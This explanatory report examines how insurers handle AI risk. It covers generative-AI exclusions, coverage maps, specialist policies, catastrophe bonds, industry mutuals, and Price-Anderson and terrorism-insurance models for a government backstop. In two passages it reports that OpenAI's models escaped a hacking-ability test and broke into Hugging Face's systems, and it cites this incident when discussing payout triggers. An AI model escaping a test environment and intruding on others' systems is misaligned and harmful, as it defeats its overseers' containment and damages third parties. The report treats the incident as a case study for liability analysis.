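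Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their customers managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues treat the difference as a warning sign, but it is a weak one because the surveys covered different groups and agents are harder to govern than most AI.

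Silent cover can also hide how much an insurer could lose from one model's failure, because the exposure is spread over several kinds of policy (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers that rely on one model, and each customer holds cyber, professional and directors' policies, each with a $5 million limit. If the insurer checks only its cyber policies, it will find a maximum loss of $5 billion, but the maximum across all three kinds of policy is $15 billion.

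### Exclusions for AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers use. It published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could begin attaching them to policies in January 2026.

| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
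| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 47 could remove a small chatbot company's cover if a family sued it over a teenager's death. The exclusion would affect rejected job applicants much less, because discrimination by employers is usually covered by other kinds of insurance, not general liability policies.

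Verisk's exclusion forms are optional, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, a US association of independent insurance agents. The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create "content or responses." Trout and colleagues consider this definition workable for an exclusion but note that it groups simple chatbots with agents that act on their own. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

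Other insurers have written their own definitions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* predicts lawsuits over these definitions. For example, an insurer could argue that a hiring tool's score for an application is a "response," even if the tool doesn't write anything.

The insurer W. R. Berkley avoids this problem with a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026), Berkley's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system," so it could easily include older software that sorts or predicts. The exclusion also applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS observes that Berkley could therefore invoke it whenever a claimant asserts that AI was involved, however weak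 the evidence.

This gives claimants a reason to leave AI out of a complaint if they want the defendant's insurance to pay. Some AI losses would then reach insurers as ordinary negligence claims, making the data on AI losses even worse.

#### Filed, approved and in use

Trades Coverage, a licensed insurance seller, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that 2,369 of them were already in force. All but 123 of the records concerned policy types that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

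A record in force only means that an insurer may use the form in the state where it filed. The insurer might attach the form to every policy, to a few risky ones or to none. An insurer can also create dozens of records by filing in many states. The headline of a later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), incorrectly equates these records with policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and one of the largest, AIG, said it had no current plans to use its own.

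The best-known figure comes from the news site The Information, which reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from large insurers to exclude AI losses. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. Regulators mainly check whether a policy form complies with state law, so a high approval rate doesn't mean they think AI is uninsurable. The rate also doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

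That number will become clearer as businesses renew their policies. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said insurers were still deciding which policies to change and how broadly. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies and warned brokers that most clients hadn't checked. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, gave a similar warning in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, but the warning is plausible because few customers read every change at renewal.

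A new exclusion can also affect mistakes that a firm has already made, because the professional liability policy that applies is usually the one in force when the claim is made. If an AI tool gives bad advice in October 2026, the firm accepts an AI exclusion in January 2027 and the client sues in March, the firm may have no cover, because the old policy has expired and the new one excludes the claim.

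#### The dispute over "arising out of"

Many US courts have held that a loss "arises out of" something if there is even a fairly loose causal connection between the two. But courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Lyons expects the new exclusions to produce a generation of disputes over their scope.

Some insurers have tried to settle the question with broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The table applies the different wordings to a contractor whose staircase collapses and injures someone.

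| What the contractor used AI for | "Arising out of," read narrowly | "Arising out of," read broadly | "In any way involving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the staircase | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Calculating the number of bolts, which an engineer then checked | Probably covered | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Writing the invoice | Covered | Covered | Possibly excluded |

The case in the middle row will probably cause the most trouble. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage told Rosanes that an exclusion could apply even if the contractor used AI for only a small part of a project. Cost estimating is already the most common use of AI among contractors in an industry survey that Rosanes cites.

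#### Finding replacement cover

When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. By contrast, Trades Coverage found no admitted product that replaces the cover ISO's AI exclusions remove. An admitted insurer has a state license and files its policies with the regulator, and a state fund usually pays part of its claims if it fails. Specialist insurers outside that system can write more unusual policies, but their customers don't have the same protection.

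The gap may be narrower for some small firms. In March 2026, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy covering bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from AI, according to TianPan.co's *Nobody Will Underwrite Your Agent* (2026). CG 40 47 excludes much the same kinds of loss.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. CFC, a London-based insurer, added wording for this cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

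### A map of 55 AI threats

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of the market. They listed 55 threats, from false output to attacks on AI agents, and compared them with 26 items: 14 products that name AI, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently sorted each of the 1,430 combinations into one of four categories, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious category when they couldn't agree.

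| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | – |

Nine products affirmatively covered copyright infringement, and nine covered attacks that trick a model into misclassifying something, the most for any risk. Eight covered false output. No product affirmatively covered losses from employees' unapproved use of AI, and none covered the combined losses that the failure of a major model would cause across many insurers.

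The 52.7 percent figure is based on insurers' public statements, so it does not show what they would pay on a claim. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They did not see the contracts, which might contain exceptions or a low limit for that threat. They call the figure an upper bound and say that requiring evidence from actual policies would make it much lower.

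Leung and colleagues recorded only three threats as excluded by the ISO forms, compared with 39 for Berkley's wording, but they expect the ISO forms to apply more widely in practice. If courts read the ISO forms broadly enough to exclude 39 threats too, and the 36 additional threats had no position before, the affirmative share would fall to 48.9 percent.

The map also gives a start-up's new product the same weight as a type of policy that hundreds of insurers sell. Affirmative cover can therefore occupy most of the positions on the map even if most businesses don't have it.

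An earlier map suggests almost the opposite. The broker Aon compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight standard types of business insurance, and the Geneva Association adapted the result in 2025. According to CSIS, cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. These figures overstate how far insurers have retreated from AI, because many standard policies never covered the loss in question. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't pay for a patent dispute whether or not AI was involved. The two maps are compatible if most affirmative cover comes from specialist products, as Leung and colleagues found.

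### Policies that name AI

The specialist products differ mainly in what triggers payment.

| Seller | Since | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | A model performs worse than an agreed level |
| AXA XL | October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights or a breach of the EU's AI Act |
| Armilla | April 2025 | AI underperforms, produces false output or breaks regulations |
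| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | An AI agent fails and causes a loss |
| Coalition | December 2025 | A deepfake impersonates the business, which then needs help to respond |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Someone sues over the customer's use of generative AI |

Suppose a lender's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate to 2 percent of customers, twice the error rate its supplier guaranteed. A performance policy could pay once the parties confirm the error rate, even if no customer has noticed. Testudo's policy would apply only if someone sued, and Coalition's deepfake cover wouldn't apply. A performance policy is therefore better suited to harms that people rarely detect, but the money goes to the supplier or the lender, and customers benefit only if one of them passes it on.

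Several of these sellers are *managing general agents*, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Armilla, for example, relies on Chaucer and Axis Capital. Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes the standard as a combination of existing frameworks and checks designed for AI agents. Trout and colleagues say the largest deployments will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

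AXA XL's cover applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a business that only uses ChatGPT can't rely on it. CSIS criticizes this restriction because such businesses probably need the cover most. But the restriction makes sense for the insurer, which can inspect a customer's own model much more easily than OpenAI's.

Sellers advertise their limits but usually quote premiums privately, so outsiders can't compare prices. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive and in short supply. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two thirds of businesses said they would pay at least 10 percent more for cover that included generative AI. For a firm that pays $40,000 a year for liability insurance, a 10 percent increase is $4,000. If the extra cover had a limit of $5 million, the added premium would fund one payout of the full limit about every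 1,250 years, before any expenses or cost of capital. Many customers may want AI cover but be unwilling to pay what a specialist has to charge.

### Failures of upstream models

Most businesses that use AI depend on a model that another company runs. Trout and colleagues think the most workable way for insurers to limit accumulation risk today is to exclude losses from failures of these upstream models, including outages, defects and hallucinations (false output presented as fact).

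Such an exclusion is hard to apply. Suppose a travel company's AI agent sells 4,000 tickets for $500 less than the correct fare, a loss of $2 million. If the company gave the agent an outdated price list, the company made the mistake and the policy would pay. If the list was correct and the model generated the wrong fares, the exclusion would apply. An investigator could tell which happened from logs of the agent's instructions, the documents it read, the model version and each answer. Without logs, repeating the task may not reveal the cause, because a model can give different answers to the same question and the provider may have updated it since.

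In US courts, the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs would tend to help the travel company unless its policy made good records a condition of cover. An insurer that excludes upstream failures but doesn't require logs could still have to pay for those failures.

Excluding every hallucination that originates in a provider's model would also defeat much of the purpose of AI insurance, since few customers train their own models. Insurers are mainly concerned with how many customers one failure affects. A narrower exclusion could apply only if the same failure hit more than, say, 100 businesses. The policy would still cover isolated mistakes, but the insurer would need the provider's help to count the businesses affected.

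Coverage under many older cyber policies depends on how they define a "user." If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover damage by a company's own AI agent. CSIS reports that security experts have advised companies to check the definition.

### Insurance for the AI developers

Foundation model providers need far more cover than specialist insurers offer. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. This figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed its cover since. Less is known about Anthropic's insurance. CSIS reports that the company agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds and has considered using investors' money for future settlements.

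Anthropic's copyright settlement illustrates why insurers are cautious. Authors accused the company of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 it agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts for willful infringement, so an insurer estimating the possible award would have faced a range from $360 million to $72 billion. The insurer could also have argued that the company downloaded the books deliberately, since liability policies often don't cover deliberate acts.

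OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that insures its owner. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance directly. But if OpenAI put $500 million into one and bought no reinsurance, a $2 billion judgment would still cost OpenAI $2 billion. CSIS calls the arrangement "a balance sheet partition" because it moves the firm's money without adding any from outside.

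AI providers also limit by contract what they owe customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other providers have comparable terms. Under such a cap, a clinic that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million to an AI error could recover at most $60,000 from the provider. The clinic or its insurer would bear the other $4.94 million.

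The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that AI output infringes someone's rights. They don't offer the same protection against claims of wrongful death, discrimination or defamation.

The cap in the clinic's contract generally doesn't bind its patients, who could still sue the provider for an injury. They would have to show that the provider was legally responsible, and the provider would probably blame the clinic for misusing the model. People with no connection to the provider are in a similar position. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for complete logs and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had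 not agreed when CSIS described the case. The incident did little damage, but a victim with serious losses would have had to claim on its own cyber policy or sue OpenAI.

### Where the losses fall

The table shows the likely result for different losses in the United States. Individual policies vary.

| Loss | What insurance may pay | Who bears most of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants | Discrimination claims, under employment or professional liability policies | Applicants, most of whom never claim |
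| Exhaust from a data centre makes residents ill | Little, because most liability policies exclude pollution | Residents |
| A companion chatbot contributes to a death | Possibly a silent general liability policy, but nothing if it includes CG 40 47 | The developer, or the family if the developer can't pay |
| A chatbot gives customers costly wrong advice | Professional liability or AI cover, up to the limit | The firm that uses the chatbot |
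| A deepfake tricks an employee into sending money | The cost of responding, and the stolen money if the crime policy covers it | The firm |
| A customer's AI output infringes copyright | Often not needed, because the model provider has promised to pay | The model provider |
| A faulty model update harms 10,000 businesses | A small part, because of low limits and upstream exclusions | The businesses and their customers |
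| A societal-scale loss | Very little of the total | The public, unless governments pay |

Who bears an excluded loss depends on the firm's assets. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets sells an AI agent that checks prescriptions, and the agent's errors injure patients. The company either has $25 million of cover or has lost that cover through an AI exclusion. The table assumes that patients win in court but recover nothing from the model provider, and it ignores deductibles and legal costs.

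| Total harm | Cover | Insurer pays | Company pays | Patients bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $25 million | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 million | Excluded | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| $50 million | Excluded | $0 | $10 million | $40 million |
| $200 million | $25 million | $25 million | $10 million | $165 million |
| $200 million | Excluded | $0 | $10 million | $190 million |

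If the harm is $5 million, the exclusion costs the company $5 million and the patients nothing. If the harm is $50 million or more, the company loses everything it has with or without the policy, and the patients receive $25 million less because of the exclusion.

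## Paying for losses too large for private insurers

A business that needs more cover than one insurer will sell usually buys it in layers. Each layer has a limit and an *attachment point*, the size of loss at which it starts to pay. A layer with attachment point *a* and limit *m* pays this much toward a loss *L*:

min(*m*, max(0, *L* − *a*)).

The layers together form a *coverage tower*. Trout and colleagues propose one for AI catastrophes, with private money covering the first losses and the government covering the excess. The amounts in this version are invented.

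| Layer | Part of the loss it covers | Pays toward a $3 billion loss | Pays toward a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own money | First $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Insurers | $0.1–0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| A mutual owned by AI developers | $0.5–5 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | $5–5.5 billion | $0 | $0.5 billion |
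| Shared liability across the industry | $5.5–20 billion | $0 | $14.5 billion |
| Government | Above $20 billion | $0 | $80 billion |

The mutual and the bonds collect money before a loss, so victims can be fairly sure it exists, but the people who supply it want a return every year. Shared liability and government backstops raise most of their money after a loss. They cost little in years without one, but those who owe the money may be unable or unwilling to pay.

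### A mutual owned by AI developers

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders. It spreads a loss among several companies, whereas a captive with a single owner leaves the loss with that owner. Members pay annual premiums, and many mutuals can charge them more after a bad year. The mutual pays when a member has a covered loss, such as a court judgment.

Suppose five developers each put $1 billion into a mutual. One of them could spend $20 million on a safeguard that lowers its yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard saves the mutual $50 million a year on average, but the developer's share is only $10 million. The developer would therefore skip the safeguard unless the mutual required it or offered a large enough discount. The other four members have good reason to insist on the safeguard, because they get the remaining $40 million.

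Trout and colleagues consider a mutual promising because members can set common standards, put pressure on careless rivals and pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. Their main example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear plant owners set up. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each US plant site must have at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilize and clean up the site after an accident, and only NEIL provides it.

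NEIL is a better precedent for inspecting members than for compensating the public. The NRC-required insurance it provides covers a member's own site, while a separate pool of conventional insurers covers harm to the public. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to the public itself, with far fewer members to share the cost. Its inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, and developers would be reluctant to give that access to a company partly owned by their competitors.

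### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes that AI developers get cover from investors through bonds that work like those for hurricanes. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money, and the developer would pay them a yearly coupon.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money a year. They would pay investors that 2 percent plus four to six times as much again for taking the risk:

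2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

The coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, which is within the range for recent cyber bonds. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil consider this a minimum and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, partly because regulators might require developers to buy cover. A $5 billion market would cover a twentieth of a $100 billion loss.

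The price may also put developers off. At 10 percent a year, five developers would together pay $500 million over ten years for $500 million of cover. If the bond pays out either in full or not at all, it has an 18 percent chance of paying out in that time. A developer that could survive the loss might prefer to save the money. The bond is more useful to a developer that couldn't, and to its victims, because the cash would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

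#### What would trigger payment

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Payment matches legal responsibility | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Payment is fast | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which company was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones' failures |

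OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and did little damage. A trigger based on unauthorized access might have caused a full payout, but a model that gave millions of people bad medical advice might never set it off. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that the money moves into escrow after a measurable event and a court later decides whether to release it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

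#### Whether investors could price the bonds

Reti and Weil would link each coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so that safer developers pay less. If a good score lowered a developer's coupon from 14 percent to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. That saving would be small at first compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that Reti and Weil estimate leading developers already spend on safety research and compliance.

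Trout and colleagues object that investors know much less about the risk than developers do, and that bonds would not remove the need for the expensive tests and audits that insurers require. They add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Reti and Weil accept the need for audits and public disclosure, and expect the index to draw on existing testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research.

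The two sides disagree more about what the price would reveal. Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, or because they already own technology stocks, which would probably fall in a serious AI disaster just as the bonds lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks, but investors would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of the hedge.

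### Shared liability and the Price-Anderson Act

Under *shared residual liability*, the company that causes a catastrophe pays first, and the rest of its industry pays part of what that company can't. The law imposes this arrangement, so companies can't opt out as they could with a mutual. Trout and colleagues think it would encourage developers to police one another. They argue that a disaster caused by one AI company already damages the reputation of the others, and that shared liability would turn that damage into a definite amount of money they owe.

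The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main US precedent. It makes the owner of a commercial reactor responsible for all nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier made the mistake. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defenses. In return, the act limits the total that victims can claim.

The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. If a court finds that this may not be enough, they can owe another 5 percent each. With that addition, the two layers total about $16.3 billion.

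The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident. If they had to hold $15 billion in advance at a cost of 10 percent a year, they would pay almost $16 million per reactor every year. The drawback is that collecting the full amount after an accident would take more than six years, because the maximum payment is $24.7 million per reactor per year (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

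To cover this delay, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* allows the NRC to ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners' later payments repay with interest. If an owner runs short of money, the NRC can also guarantee its payments and take a claim on the owner's plant in return.

Trout and colleagues' figure of about $13 billion for the industry layer appears to be out of date. Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) reports that the maximum payment per reactor rose from $131 million to $158 million. For 95 reactors, the old maximum plus the 5 percent surcharge comes to $13.1 billion.

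The first layer worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No US accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay.

#### What the law promises above the industry layer

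Trout and colleagues describe the third layer as government cover, and CSIS writes that the federal government backs the first two layers. The law is less definite for today's commercial reactors. If damage exceeds the limit, Congress must review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. The U.S. Code sets aside no money for this but allows Congress to tax reactor owners to pay for it.

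Victims therefore have only a political promise of compensation for losses above $16.3 billion, with no insurance policy to claim on. They can't sue the reactor owner for the rest, because the act caps the owner's liability. A future Congress might well pay in full, but it could also argue for years about the amount.

The description of a government layer was accurate in 1957, when the act promised up to $500 million of federal money above the private insurance. Congress later replaced that layer with the industry layer. The federal government still makes a definite promise to cover reactors too small to join the industry layer, up to a total of $560 million including their insurance, and contractors at Department of Energy sites, up to $16.6 billion.

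Losses could far exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to step in. It calculates that the cap for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion, because three reactors failed and the industry layer could apply once for each. Congress would have to decide what to do about any losses above that.

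#### A $100 billion AI loss

Suppose an AI failure caused $100 billion of damage, and Congress had copied the current nuclear limits for five large developers.

| Source | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| The AI industry, including the surcharge | $15.8 billion | 15.8% |
| No guaranteed source | $83.7 billion | 83.7% |

Each developer would owe about $3.2 billion, 19 times the $166 million per reactor. If the developer responsible went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.9 billion each.

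Comparing an AI developer with a single reactor overstates the difference, since one company can own many reactors. An owner of 20 would owe $3.3 billion, about the same as an AI developer. But the electricity company could keep selling power from its undamaged plants while it paid in installments. An AI disaster might drive customers and investors away from all five developers at once, leaving them less able to pay. A fall in AI companies' share prices would also hurt insurers, which invest part of their reserves in shares. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release.

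Dividing the bill would also be harder than charging per reactor, because AI developers differ so much in size that equal shares could bankrupt the smallest. If Congress divided the bill by revenue, the largest developer would pay most of it even when a small one had taken the risk. Developers outside the United States might not pay at all.

Sharing losses can weaken a developer's incentive to limit its own risks, as it does in a mutual. If a developer can afford to pay for all the damage in the industry layer, splitting the bill equally among five developers reduces its payment by four fifths. The other four would have a strong reason to watch it, but could do little without a legal right to inspect its models. They would also have a reason to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

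Congress would also have to decide which company would be liable for an AI disaster, as the reactor owner is for a nuclear accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues for making AI developers strictly and exclusively liable, largely because they can prevent these disasters most cheaply. Victims would then know whom to sue, and insurers would know which company bears the risk. But a deployer that removes a model's safeguards could escape the victims' claims. The developer would need a contract that lets it recover money from the deployer, which would help only if the deployer could pay.

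Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than "AI incidents," and Tran expects disputes over which events qualify. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack and ordinary software to carry it out, a court would have to decide whether five AI companies owe billions of dollars for the attack.

### Terrorism insurance after September 11

The September 11 attacks cost an estimated $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including about $56 billion of direct losses in lives and property. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how people spent and traveled. Insurers made the damage worse by excluding terrorism from their policies, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. This grounded planes and stopped major construction projects.

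Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses cover for terrorism and has the government pay part of the losses. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the threshold since 2020. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the program. The insurer then pays 20 percent of losses above the deductible and the government pays 80 percent, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Study of Small Insurer Competitiveness in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Marketplace* (2025). The program covers losses up to $100 billion a year.

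For example, an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $700 million of terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million. It would also pay $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

Insurers returned to the market. About a quarter of large businesses bought terrorism cover in 2003. Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that the share is now nearly 80 percent on some measures. Cover is also cheap. Insurers have collected an estimated $68.3 billion in premiums for it in total, little more than a fifth of the premiums for the same types of insurance in 2024 alone. The program helped, but prices would probably have fallen anyway as the years passed without another attack on that scale.

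The Congressional Research Service also reports that insurers provide 30 to 35 percent of terrorism cover without a specific charge. This resembles their mistake before September 2001, but they now have less reason to correct it because the government would pay most of a very large loss and charges them nothing in advance.

Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. "Straight subsidy" is slightly too harsh, since the Treasury can, and sometimes must, recover some of its payments later through a surcharge on commercial policies. But the surcharge is the same percentage for a warehouse as for a famous skyscraper, so it doesn't reward anyone for reducing the risk.

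The program depends on Congress renewing it. By September 2026, both chambers had approved seven-year extensions that differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On December 8, the House voted to send an extension to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

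The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program would cover few AI disasters. It can cover a cyberattack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, but not a faulty model update. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank focused on national security, argues that terrorism causes only a small part of the losses that cyber insurance covers, and that cyber risk needs a separate federal reinsurance program (FDD, 2026). This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because many of its possible failures would be accidents.

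Britain set up a different kind of program, Pool Re, in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual owned by its member insurers, and it pays the British Treasury for a guarantee. In 2018 it began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism.

### Two proposals for a government backstop

Governments can cover rare losses cheaply because they can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the money in advance. Suppose the $100 billion loss in the first table has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The government's $80 billion layer then has an expected cost of $8 million a year. A private insurer that held $80 billion for this layer alone, at an annual capital cost of 10 percent, would have to charge about $8 billion a year.

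Trout's 2024 proposal would use this advantage to charge developers for the full harm they might cause. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. The government would estimate the damage from possible disasters, and experts would estimate their probability in a survey. In return, the government would pay claims against the developer without going through an insurer.

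For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the developer would pay a fee of $10 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $5 million. It would save less on a liability policy, because the price of the policy does not include harm beyond the developer's assets. The fee could even reflect the chance of human extinction, because the developer would pay it in advance, as it would a tax on pollution.

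The fees would help to fund safety research through a matching formula called *quadratic financing*. If developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, it receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

The government would add $20 million to a project that receives $1 million from each of five developers, but nothing to a project that receives $5 million from a single developer. The formula favors research that many developers find useful, but it also rewards developers that secretly agree to support one another's projects, so the government would have to police collusion.

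The fee depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and forecasts of that probability differ so much that a fee based on one group of experts could be hundreds of times higher than a fee based on another. Linking the fee to computing power is also a problem because two models of the same size can have very different safeguards, and the fee reflects those safeguards only if the experts know about them.

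CSIS proposes a more cautious approach, in which Congress would prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, after a national incident database and a survey of exclusions had shown which losses insurers won't cover. CSIS prefers the layers of Price-Anderson to the terrorism program, although its key judgments recommend a backstop modeled on the terrorism program. In the layered version it describes, private insurance would cover roughly $500 million and the industry would contribute tens of billions of dollars before the government paid.

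| | Trout (2024) | CSIS (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The government | Private insurers and developers, then the AI industry |
| What developers pay in advance | A compulsory fee for each training run | Premiums for the private layer |
| What triggers government payment | Claims from a disaster that the program covers | A certified AI catastrophe above a set loss |
| When it starts | Before developers train the next large models | After better data show a need |
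| Main incentive for safety | A fee that rises with the estimated risk | Private money at stake below the government's layer |

CSIS wants the law to specify the type of model failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies it. Unclear terms could lead to disputes like Merck's over NotPetya, in which its insurers spent years arguing about whether the cyberattack was an act of war. But a definition that covered only failures of foundation models might exclude a disaster that began with interactions among many small agents.

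The two proposals also differ on how dangerous it is to wait. CSIS argues that Congress can't set sensible limits for a backstop without loss data. Trout and colleagues would start planning now, because the worst time to negotiate is after a disaster, when insurers may already have left the market. A sensible compromise would be to settle the definitions, the order of payment and the official in charge early, and adjust the amounts as data arrive. Data from ordinary incidents would improve the estimates for the lower layers but might never show how large the government's layer should be.

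In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, starting in three regions. CSIS reports that the aim is to speed up adoption. A reserve with that aim may make AI easier to insure without making developers pay for the risks they create.

### Subsidies and the government's existing exposure

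The main objection to a backstop is that it makes a dangerous activity cheaper. If the government provides the $80 billion layer for free, the guarantee is worth $8 million a year to developers when the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, but $800 million when it is 1 in 100. The subsidy is therefore largest when the technology is most dangerous. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act make the same point about its cap on liability, which spares reactor owners part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act compensates victims faster and with more certainty than an ordinary lawsuit against a company that might be bankrupt.

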